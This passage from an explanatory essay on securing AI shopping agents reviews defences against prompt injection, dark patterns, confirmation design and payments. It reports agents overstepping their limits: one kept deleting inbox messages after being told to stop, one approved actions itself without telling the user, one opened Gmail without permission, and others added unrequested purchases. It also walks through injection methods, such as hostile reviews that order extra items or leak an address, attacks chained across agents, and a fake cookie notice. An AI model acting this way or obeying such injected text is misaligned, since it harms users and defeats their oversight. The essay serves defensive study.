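The network list is the hardest to get right. A shop's page often loads pictures and code from several other companies, and the payment company may send the user on to her bank. If the developer leaves out one address, the checkout page may not load. Allowing a whole group of addresses is an easy fix, but it can allow access to much more than the task needs. Docker, which makes container software, warns that the default list for its agent sandboxes includes `*.googleapis.com`. The asterisk covers every address that ends this way, so the rule permits many services besides the AI ones, including file storage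 that anyone can rent, where an attacker could collect stolen documents.

Even a perfect list of permitted addresses can't keep the receipt completely private. The agent's model has to read the receipt, so its contents may go to the company that runs the model. The shop is on the list and accepts text from customers, so a hostile review there could tell the agent to post the receipt in a public review, where the attacker could read it. Browser makers can limit which sites an agent may combine in one task, but that wouldn't help here because the shop is the only site involved.

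The user's account at the shop is also exposed. If the agent works in her logged-in session, it can do things there that the narrow token would have prevented. The agent needs access to the shop to do its job, and the operating system has almost no way to tell a wrong order from the purchase she wanted, because an order for one filter and an order for five are both encrypted messages to the same server.

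## Protecting the agent from instructions hidden in content

The operating system handles an order for five filters the same way as an order for one, so the agent has to resist prompt injections such as the instruction in the review to order five. Anyone with an account can post a review, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

An attacker may want the agent to do something unrelated to the task, such as copying the user's address into a public review. Or he may want it to take the right action with the wrong details, such as ordering his own overpriced filter. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind parameter injection. It is harder to notice because the user did ask for an order.

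### Why the model can't just ignore the review

A language model receives its whole conversation as a single sequence of text. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, write this down formally. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the messages sent to the model and r₁, r₂ and so on are its responses, the model draws its next response from a probability distribution that depends on

p₁ + r₁ + p₂ + r₂ + … + pₙ

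where the plus sign joins pieces of text end to end. The user's request is p₁. When the agent opens the filter page, its software adds the page's text, reviews included, as one of the later messages. Every part of the sequence can influence the response, and nothing in the formula marks p₁ as an order and the review as material to read. Developers can add a label warning that the next passage comes from a website, but the label is text too. The model has only learned to give it weight.

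If the agent were told to disregard reviews, it could miss that the filter doesn't fit the user's jug, since a review may be the only place that mentions it. The agent can't disregard all instructions on web pages either. A shop may legitimately tell visitors to choose a size before adding a filter to the basket, and an agent that ignored this would get stuck.

### How an agent carries data between sites

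Browsers protect users from hostile code on web pages mainly through the same-origin policy, which stops a page from reading data that belongs to another origin. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port, so `https://shop.example` and `https://mail.example` are different origins. Even if a user is logged in to both, code on the shop's page can't read her email.

The policy restricts the code in pages, but an agent works across pages the way a person does. Instructions hidden in a review could lead it to open the user's mailbox, copy a message and paste it into a form at the shop. The user is allowed to do each of these things herself, so the browser doesn't block them. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that a compromised agent free to use any site would in effect bypass Site Isolation, the system Chrome uses to keep sites apart.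 The risk is worst in the user's own browser, where she is already logged in to many sites. But agents can't be limited to one site, because some tasks need several, as in Parker's example of an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a basket at a shop.

### Trained resistance and filters

Developers usually begin by training the model on known attacks to keep to the user's request. They may also mark or encode text from strangers to make its origin more obvious to the model, a technique called spotlighting. Google does both for its agent in Chrome. A third option is a filter, a separate model that screens pages and removes or blocks anything that looks like an injected instruction.

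Researchers have mostly tested these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks while reading content that contains attacks. Its standard attack is a fixed, prewritten text. Ma and colleagues added an adaptive attacker, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, which uses the results of earlier attempts to guess what kind of defence is in place and write a new attempt. It gets six rounds for each target, and the only feedback it receives is how often an attempt succeeded.

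The table gives their results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, rounded to whole percentages. Each attack rate covers 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and the last column covers 57 tasks.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 52% | 67% |
| DataFilter, which removes suspected instructions | 13% | 33% | 65% |
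| PIGuard, which detects injections | 0% | 28% | 44% |
| ProtectAI, which detects injections | 7% | 15% | 47% |
| Progent, which restricts the agent's actions | 8% | 8% | 63% |
| DRIFT, which restricts actions and judges instructions | 3% | 6% | 49% |
| ROPE, which tracks where data came from | 6% | 4% | 60% |
| CaMeL, which plans before reading | 0% | Under 1% | 26% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. It also stopped the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks, because it removed content the agent needed. Defences that limit what the agent can do resisted attacks much better than those that try to recognise hostile text. ROPE did well, but Ma and some of the same colleagues developed it, so the result needs independent confirmation. In a few cases the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, partly because the researchers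 required its text to differ from every text it started from.

GPT-4o-mini is an old, weak model. Claude Haiku 4.5 did far better without any added defence. The fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases and the adaptive one in about 1.8%. Training evidently helps a great deal. Spotlighting seems to help much less, since adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in about 35% of cases without it and 36% with it.

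How the user words her request also matters. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 43% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details. The rate was 64% when the agent had to find some details in outside content, and 88% when the user had simply told it to do whatever a document said. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but it is plausible, because if the user hands over her to-do list, an attacker can write his instruction as another item on it, and a detector has nothing suspicious to find. The filter purchase belongs in the middle group, since the agent has to find the product. The user could move it closer to the first group by giving the model number.

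### What a success rate means over many attempts

An attacker rarely stops after one attempt, so even a 1% success rate per attempt can add up to a large risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cutting p to 0.001 lowers the chance to about 10%.

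Real attempts aren't independent. The true figure can be lower if a text that has failed against a model keeps failing for the same reason, or higher if the attacker learns from failures. An attacker can also reach many users at once. If 10,000 agents read the same review and 1% of them follow its hidden instructions, he can expect about 100 successes from a single post.

A success rate therefore means little unless we also know how many attempts the attacker made and how hard they tried. The 28% for PIGuard comes from the best text found in a six-round search, so it isn't comparable with a 1% rate for a single attempt. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers with access to the model's weights, a lot of computing power and full knowledge of the defence brought success rates against many published defences back above 90%. Most attackers of a shopping agent won't have a commercial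 model's weights, but they can pay for access to a good language model and use it to write malicious reviews.

The benchmarks have flaws too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that in some AgentDojo tasks the attack overwrites information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill it has to pay. The agent then fails the task even if it resists the attack. This distorts the scores for tasks completed under attack, but not the scores for tasks without an attack.

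Google tests Chrome's agent against malicious sites that its own systems generate, and uses the success rates to judge each change. Parker doesn't publish those rates, so outsiders can assess the design but not how well it works.

### Chrome's layers of defence

Parker accepts that the model planning the agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" because it reads web pages, so Google adds several checks around it.

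**The User Alignment Critic** is a second Gemini model that approves or rejects each action before the browser carries it out. It receives the user's goal and a description of the proposed action, but no unfiltered web content, so instructions hidden in a review can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the planning model gets feedback and tries again, or can return control to the user after repeated failures.

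**Agent Origin Sets** limit which sites an agent can use during a task. One set contains origins the agent may only read, and the other contains origins where it may also click and type. Chrome hides embedded content from the agent if it comes from any other origin, as most advertisements do. A gating function, which also sees no untrusted content, decides whether to add a site the planner requests. An agent could leak a secret by putting it in a web address, so Chrome also allows addresses written by the model only if they are known and public.

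A classifier checks each page for prompt injection while the planning model works, and can block actions based on a page it flags as hostile. The agent is also supposed to ask the user to confirm before it makes a purchase or takes another sensitive step.

Suppose the review tells the agent to fetch a message from the user's mailbox. The gating function should deny access, because the user has already supplied the filter's model number and the agent doesn't need the mailbox to buy the filter. If the user had instead asked the agent to find the number in an old email, the mailbox would be relevant, and the agent could both read from it and write to the shop. The limit would then no longer prevent the leak, although the critic might.

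If the review contains an instruction to order five filters, the origin sets don't help, because the shop is the right site. The critic is likely to detect the quantity of five. It is much less likely to detect that a review has steered the agent to an inferior filter at €39, because the user wanted a filter added to the basket.

Google Cloud claims that if an attack tries to hijack the agent, "the Critic vetoes the action instantly." Parker's aim is more modest, to make attacks difficult and costly, which seems a better description of a check that relies on another language model's judgment. Unlike the full design, the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it didn't yet distinguish sites the agent may read from sites where it may act. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the security boundaries.

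### Keeping three abilities apart

The programmer Simon Willison proposed a simpler test that doesn't depend on detecting attacks. An agent is dangerous when it has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can send information out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Each ability is fairly safe without the other two. For example, an agent that reads hostile reviews can't leak private data if it has no access to any or no way to send it out.

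An ordinary purchase involves all three, even on one site. The user's account contains her address and order history, the reviews come from strangers, and the agent can post a review or write a note to a seller. The operator could split the task between two agents. The first would compare filters without logging in and pass only a product number to the second, which can order but never sees the reviews. The agent exposed to an attacker's text would then have no private data to reveal.

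The rule mainly protects against data theft. A review could still lead the first agent to pass on the wrong product number, and the second would order that product. Splitting a task between agents is also harder when the task needs the abilities together. To reply to an email, for example, an agent has to read a stranger's message, consult private records and send an answer.

### Planning before reading: CaMeL

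CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, makes this separation stricter. It builds on an earlier proposal of Willison's to use two models, one that plans but never sees untrusted content and one that reads it but can't act. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the water filter, it might look like this:

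```python
page = read_page("shop.example/filters")
choice = ask_reader("Which filter fits a Model B jug?",
                    page, ProductNumber)
total = set_basket(product=choice, quantity=1,
                   subscription=False)
if total <= 40:
    place_order()
```

CaMeL carries out the task in these steps:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the list of available actions, and writes the whole program before anyone opens the shop's page.
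2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the page under the name `page` without showing it to the planning model.
3. The reading model receives the page and the question. It can't call any actions, and it has to answer with a product number.
4. The interpreter labels the answer with its sources and with who may read it. Anything the program computes from the answer inherits those labels.
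5. Before each action, a policy checks the action, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

The hostile review reaches only the reading model. It can't change the quantity, because the program already contains a 1, and it can't add a step that opens the user's mailbox. It can still make the reading model return the wrong product number. A policy that refused any product number from untrusted text would block every purchase, because the number always comes from the shop's page.

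Nikolaou and colleagues add a check between planning and execution. Their system turns the planning model's program into a diagram of all the paths the program could take, and tests the diagram against rules such as "never send money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets that path as feedback and rewrites the program. This catches a bad plan before the agent acts, though the check simplifies loops and may reject some safe plans.

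CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in these benchmarks, but researchers disagree about how much it reduces the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports comparable task performance on AgentDojo, but later tests found much larger reductions. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. In Ma and colleagues' tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 70% to 40%. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

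Some of the drop in completed tasks is unavoidable. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a list, the planning model has to read the list to write the program, which exposes it to any instructions hidden there. The rest of the drop seems to depend on how well the model writes programs. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a version of CaMeL for groups of agents with five models, and found that the drop tended to shrink as models became more capable. That trend isn't uniform, since CaMeL still reduced the share of tasks DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed from 89% to 39% in Ma and colleagues' tests.

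CaMeL's labels can also miss a leak. Garby and colleagues describe a program that first sets a marker to "rich" and then changes it only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the marker as secret, but anyone who sees it learns that the user is rich. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose tracking rules they could prove sound, and it resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both failures, the program had explicitly approved untrusted data.

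**Chains of agents.** Protecting each agent separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, one summarised them, and one sent the summary to a colleague. An attacker's text in the database passed through the first two agents as harmless data. The second agent put the summary inside its request to the third, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The same could happen if a shopping agent copied a product description into its instructions for a checkout agent.

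Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The small gap between the last two suggests the weakness is rare in those tests, but an attacker who knows about it can target it.

**Agents that work from the screen.** A plan written in advance suits agents that call functions. But an agent that clicks through pages normally checks the screen before each step, and CaMeL doesn't show the screen to its planning model. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planning model prepare for many possible screens. The resulting plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

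The defence reportedly retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, it completed 62 with it within five attempts and 31 on the first. An agent buying a filter can't place five orders and keep the best one. The defence also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

The attacker can't add steps to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent follows. For example, many plans include a step that closes a cookie notice. When Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and consulting a second model, but found attacks that got past both defenses.

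### Misleading descriptions of declared actions

A dishonest shop, or someone who has altered its code, can put instructions for the agent in the descriptions of its WebMCP actions, like those in the review. They can also write a false description, for example by calling an action a price check when it places an order. A filter that looks for instructions might catch the planted ones, but it can't detect that a description is false.

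An agent also sees descriptions earlier than reviews. It may never scroll down to a hostile review, but it has to read the descriptions to use the actions. If it has several sites open, one site's description could influence how it uses another site's actions.

CaMeL offers less protection with WebMCP than its results suggest. Peters-Gill and colleagues count descriptions of actions among the trusted information that the planning model may read. That is reasonable when the agent's developer wrote them, but with WebMCP the shop writes them, so hostile text in a description could shape the plan itself. The benchmarks don't measure how often this would work, because their attackers put text in the content that actions return rather than in descriptions. Google tells agent developers to design protections against malicious text when they use WebMCP.

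A browser could reduce the risk by giving the planning model its own fixed descriptions of common actions, such as searching and adding to a basket. The shop would only match its functions to these descriptions. This would keep the shop's wording out of the plan, but it would also exclude unusual actions.

### Page designs that steer agents

The pre-ticked subscription box is a dark pattern, a design meant to lead people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. It contains no hidden instruction, but it can work on agents too. Restricting which sites an agent can visit doesn't help, because the shop itself is responsible for the design.

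*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested dark patterns on agents in 700 web tasks, 600 generated for the study and 100 taken from real websites. Each agent attempted each task ten times. The dark patterns worked on agents in 55% to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent and the set of tasks, and on people in 31% to 33%. When the researchers removed the patterns from the generated sites, no agent made the unwanted choice and nearly all completed the task, so the patterns caused the failures.

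The gap between agents and people was less clear for the category that includes pre-ticked extras and hidden fees. People fell for these in 54.5% of attempts, so the user might well have missed the subscription box herself. The best agent, running on OpenAI's o3, fell for them in 50% of attempts, compared with 62.5% for GPT-5 and 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.

*SusBench* (2025) found agents less vulnerable than DECEPTICON did. It compared five agents with 29 people, who avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns. The best agent avoided 68.3% and the others between 62.4% and 66.0%. People did about equally well in both studies, so the difference is in the agents' results. GPT-5 fell for roughly 71% of the patterns on DECEPTICON's generated sites but only about 32% in SusBench, where it ran in different agent software. The choice of patterns probably matters too, since DECEPTICON includes many that put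 obstacles in the user's way, and these worked on agents almost every time.

Cuvin and colleagues also conclude that larger models and those that reason longer are more susceptible. Their main comparison only weakly supports this, since fewer patterns worked on GPT-5 than on the older GPT-4o.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that as the number of dark patterns on a page grew, agents completed fewer tasks and fell for patterns they had previously resisted. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested a checkbox with misleading wording, where an agent has to work out what a tick means as well as whether the box is ticked.

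In Cuvin and colleagues' tests, warnings in the agent's instructions and separate guardrail models reduced the problem only partly and inconsistently. A fixed condition, such as the required subscription field or a token that rules out subscriptions, is more dependable than a general warning to be careful. But the shop has to offer it, and a shop that ticks the subscription box in advance has little reason to do so.

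## Deciding when to ask the person

If the agent shows the user her order before paying, she can still catch the pre-ticked subscription box that the agent overlooked. This step is a confirmation, in which the agent states an action and waits for her to approve it. Each confirmation takes some of her attention, and if nearly all of them concern harmless steps, she learns to approve without reading.

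### How often people read what they approve

The older evidence comes from phones. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions once, just before installation. Only 17% of people in each study paid attention to the list, and 42% of those in the laboratory didn't know it existed. In the survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions allowed. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe cancelling an installation because of its permissions.

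*How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) explains why repeated warnings stop working. People either read a question and think about it, or fall back on a habit such as clicking "OK" to continue. Repetition encourages the habit, which carries over to similar-looking warnings. An app that asks too often therefore makes other apps' questions less effective too.

Much of the newer evidence concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone prove little, because most of the commands are safe.

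Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own automatic check. The testers also weren't risking their own projects, which may have made them careless. The decline fits the habit that Felt and colleagues describe, though tiredness would produce much the same decline.

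Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that gaps in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent do everything without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

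A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts, since there is less reason to ask the person about a command that can't reach anything valuable. But Anthropic calls its own sandbox high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and allowing network access breaks the isolation.

### Choosing which actions need approval

Felt and colleagues propose interrupting people only as a last resort. If a user can easily undo an action, or its abuse would merely annoy her, the system should allow it and show which app was responsible. If she starts the action herself or can alter it, a control within the task can serve as permission, as when she picks a photo to share. Other actions need a separate dialog, unless they must work while she is away, in which case she has to approve them when she installs the app. Felt and colleagues applied these rules to 83 smartphone permissions and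 found that 55% needed no question, 23% suited a control within the task, 16% needed a dialog and 6% needed a warning at installation.

They had apps in mind, whose functions a developer has fixed in advance. An agent chooses its own steps, so its designer also has to consider whether a step is something the user asked for. A procedure for agents could use four questions:

1. Does the action depart from the request? If so, the agent should first look for a way to stay within it, and ask only if there is none.
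2. Can the user undo it with little effort?
3. If she can't, what would a mistake cost her or anyone else?
4. Does it disclose data to somebody who doesn't already have it? She can't take back a disclosure, so this can matter even when the action is free.

An agent should ask the person before acting unless the action stays within the request, discloses nothing new, and is either easy to undo or too minor to matter.

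The first question keeps the agent from offering the user something she has already ruled out. People accept such offers surprisingly often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as adding $12 travel insurance. Participants who had to approve every action separately approved 40% of these extra actions, and 35% of them approved the insurance. Some may have thought the insurance was a good idea, and nobody was spending real money. But a user who asked for a one-time purchase might also tap "Yes" when the agent offers a delivery every three months, so the agent should untick the box without asking.

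A fixed list of dangerous actions would be too crude for this procedure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners decided whether to let an agent act based on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. For example, giving the shop the user's address is part of buying the filter, but including it in a product review would be a leak.

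### Counting the prompts for one water filter

Suppose the user has logged in to the shop and supplied the filter's model number. The purchase then has about nine steps.

| Step | What a mistake would cost | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the shop | Nothing | No |
| Open the product page and reviews | Nothing | No |
| Put one filter in the basket | Nothing, as she can remove it | No |
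| Untick the subscription box | Nothing, as she can tick it again | No, but it should report the change |
| Choose delivery for €4 | Nothing until it places the order | No |
| Select her saved address | Nothing until it places the order | No, but it should show the address |
| Select her saved card | Nothing until it places the order | No |
| Place the order for €38 | Money, and the effort of a return | Yes |
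| Save the order confirmation in its own folder | Nothing, as she can delete the file | No |

Asking at every step would produce nine prompts, compared with one at purchase. Someone who gave the agent five such tasks a day would see 45 prompts instead of five. With the single prompt, the person can still catch most earlier mistakes, because a wrong filter, a wrong address or a subscription left in place would show up in the final order.

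Asking the user to approve an order at checkout can't prevent a leak that happens earlier. Suppose an agent is shopping for a water filter, and a hostile review tells it to post the user's address in a review of its own. The address would be public before the user saw the order. The browser should refuse the post outright, because buying a filter never requires posting a review.

The agent may also need to prompt the person a second time when something unexpected happens. The filter might be sold out and the nearest substitute cost €39, the only available delivery might bring the total to €43, or the shop might require a phone number it doesn't already have. The agent can't resolve these cases by itself, because continuing would mean departing from the request or disclosing new information.

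Asking once at the end works for a filter because it is easy to change. On a longer task, an early mistake can waste all the work that follows. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirmations partway through a task to a single one at the end. An agent booking a holiday should probably confirm the dates with the person before comparing hotels, then ask again before making the first non-refundable booking.

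People may also pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is imperfect, since a plan contains more to disagree with and users may reject one just to revise it.

### What a confirmation should show

A good confirmation describes the effect of the action in terms the user can check against what she wanted. "Allow the agent to click Continue?" tells her almost nothing. For the filter, the confirmation might look like this:

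```
Order 1 water filter (no. 2207) from shop.example

Total        €38.00, including €4.00 delivery
Deliver to   Your home address: 12 Mill Lane
Repeats      No
Your limits  One order, at most €40.00
Changed      The shop had selected a delivery every
             three months. The agent removed it.
```

The delivery address lets her notice if somebody has redirected the parcel. The last line should appear only when there is something to report, so that it stands out. If she refuses, she needs a way to say what she is refusing. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Here, that could mean one button for choosing a different filter and a second for ending the purchase.

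The browser or the operating system should draw this screen, because a dishonest shop could display €38 and charge more, and a hijacked agent could describe five filters as one. The browser can fill a fixed template with the values in the order it is about to send, then compare them with the limits it recorded when the user gave her instruction. This works best if the shop declares an ordering action with separate fields for the product, price and address. On an ordinary page, the browser may have to rely on the total the shop displays. Either way, the browser can't tell that filter 2207 is the wrong size for her jug.

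The software around the agent also has to enforce the stop. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

An explicit setting does not always make an agent ask first. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave users no way to approve or deny actions in that browser. It opened Gmail without permission, although ordinary ChatGPT needed permission to do so.

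Designers can't expect users to recognise a genuine confirmation by its appearance. In a 2010 study cited in slides by Felt and colleagues, 95% of participants consented to fake versions of the Windows dialog that asks before a program makes system changes. A page could also imitate the order confirmation, so clicking on an imitation must not authorise anything.

### Approvals that an agent can't produce

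*User-Driven Access Control* (2012) proposed that the operating system supply special buttons for apps to place in their own screens. When the user clicks one, the app gets access to the matching resource. This suits a purchase, because the user would have to press an order button anyway. But an agent that operates a computer can also click the button, so it would protect the user only if the system could reliably distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's.

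A safer method is to require something the agent can't supply. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product leader Vivek Vuppala recommends a passkey tap or a biometric check for riskier actions and accepts a signed-in session for routine ones. The agent can request a signature but has no access to the private key, and the user's device signs only after she touches a sensor or unlocks the device another way.

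The signature has to cover the order as well as prove who she is. If it only showed that she was present, a hijacked agent could get her touch for one filter and use it to order five. Vuppala also wants the record to state what the user saw, apply only to that request, and expire if unused. If the connection fails after she approves, the agent should be able to resend the request without creating a duplicate or asking her again.

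A touch doesn't prove that she read the screen. If every minor step required a fingerprint, people would presumably learn to give it as automatically as they click "OK", so it makes sense to reserve fingerprints for actions such as the payment.

### Rules set in advance

Users could avoid some prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan tested this by comparing three designs. One group had to approve every action. A second group used a model that approved some actions and referred the rest to them. The third group set its own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

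| Design | Average prompts for 18 actions | Extra actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18 | 60% | 142 s |
| A model approves some actions | 10 | 54% | 120 s |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 s |

The group that chose its own rules blocked the fewest extra actions, mainly because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask". These rules postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and participants then approved two thirds of the extra actions. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked only unwanted actions, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". People in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

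The study doesn't show why people with rules approved more. They saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask". Yan also added participants to that group after the random assignment, although the result was similar without them. The four categories were also very broad. Spending was a single category, so people couldn't set a rule that allowed the water filter but blocked the insurance.

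Narrower rules, such as the limits in the token for the water filter, could work better. Yan suggests letting a system propose such rules based on the user's repeated decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect only fatigue, not stable preferences, so the user should confirm each proposed rule.

### Automatic approval by a second model

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced another alternative in March, which became the default for many users in August. The agent carries out some safe actions directly, while a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks the riskier ones. Like the critic in Chrome, the classifier receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the web pages the agent has read. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

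The classifier first runs a quick check that blocks anything suspicious, including 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. A slower second check reconsiders the blocked actions and reduces wrongful blocks to 0.4%, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user.

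In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the people did, though those commands were meant to be obvious. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to, for example by treating a request to clean up a code change as consent to overwrite the project's history.

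Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

These results make automatic approval attractive for coding, where a session can produce hundreds of prompts, but they are weak evidence about shopping, where an order for the wrong filter doesn't look dangerous. In Yan's study, the model referred all seven extra actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. A second model can flag steps for the user's attention, but she may still make poor decisions about them. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, and the same caution seems right for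 payments.

### Watching the agent and taking over

Gemini's screen automation on Android stops before checkout, the step where the filter purchase needs confirmation, so that the user can review the basket and place the order herself. But Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* reported that a test version of the Google app included a broader warning that users were responsible for Gemini's actions and should "supervise it closely". The warning added that they could stop it, view its progress or take control.

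This conflicts with running work in the background, because the user can't closely supervise a virtual window she isn't looking at. Watching could also take longer than doing the task herself, since an agent in the Windows experiment described earlier took more than three times as long as sighted people. The stop before checkout protects her money without requiring continuous attention, but the warning seems to make her responsible for everything that happens before that stop.

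People also find it hard to supervise an agent when they try. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use Manus and OpenAI's Operator, both of which let a user take over the agent's computer. Fourteen ran into at least one operational error. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Participants asked for pause and stop buttons, and found the progress logs so dense that they missed the important steps.

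When Operator asked people to take over and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they had to make the slides themselves. One participant complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me". All the participants were new to such agents, and OpenAI has since built Operator into ChatGPT, so some of these problems may no longer occur. A request to take over should state exactly what the user has to do, such as "Sign in to the shop, then return control to the agent."

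### Reviewing the work afterwards

When actions are easy to reverse, the user can check the result instead of approving each step. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, because programmers can review and reverse the changes with version control. The shopping agent can likewise change the basket without asking, provided it keeps a short list of what it added and removed.

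Yan suggests a countdown for reversible actions, in which the agent announces what it will do and goes ahead after a few seconds unless the user cancels. This would suit changes to a half-full basket while the user has the page open. It would be a poor way to approve the €38 payment, because the agent would treat a user who had left the room as having agreed.

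## Paying, keeping records and undoing mistakes

Once the user approves the €38 order, the agent has to pay for it. The payment method determines who can later prove what she agreed to, and often how easily she can get her money back.

### Cards, single-use numbers and tokens

The agent can use the card saved in the user's account at the shop. It doesn't need the card number, but the bank receives no sign that software placed the order or that the user set a limit. If the shop doesn't have her card, she could type the number into her conversation with the agent, but that number would work almost anywhere until she cancelled the card. *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, says JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that pay this way, while executives at other large banks think it may be impossible to spot them.

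A single-use card number is safer. The payments company Stripe can create a virtual card in its Link wallet for the exact purchase amount, then charge the user's real card immediately afterwards. If the shop tried to charge the virtual card again three months later for an unwanted subscription, the payment should fail, though the shop could still claim that the user owed the money. According to Mint, merchants complain that virtual cards cost them more because the card networks treat these cards as commercial. Some merchants also find returns harder to process.

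Visa and Mastercard offer a third option, agentic tokens, which replace the card number and carry information about what the user wants, her spending limit and whether the agent is trusted. Link uses these tokens too, but JPMorgan has been slow to accept them. Few people pay through agents yet. Gaurang Shah, a Mastercard executive, says in PYMNTS's *Mastercard* (2026) that consumers who use agents "are definitely stopping at the recommendations."

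### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

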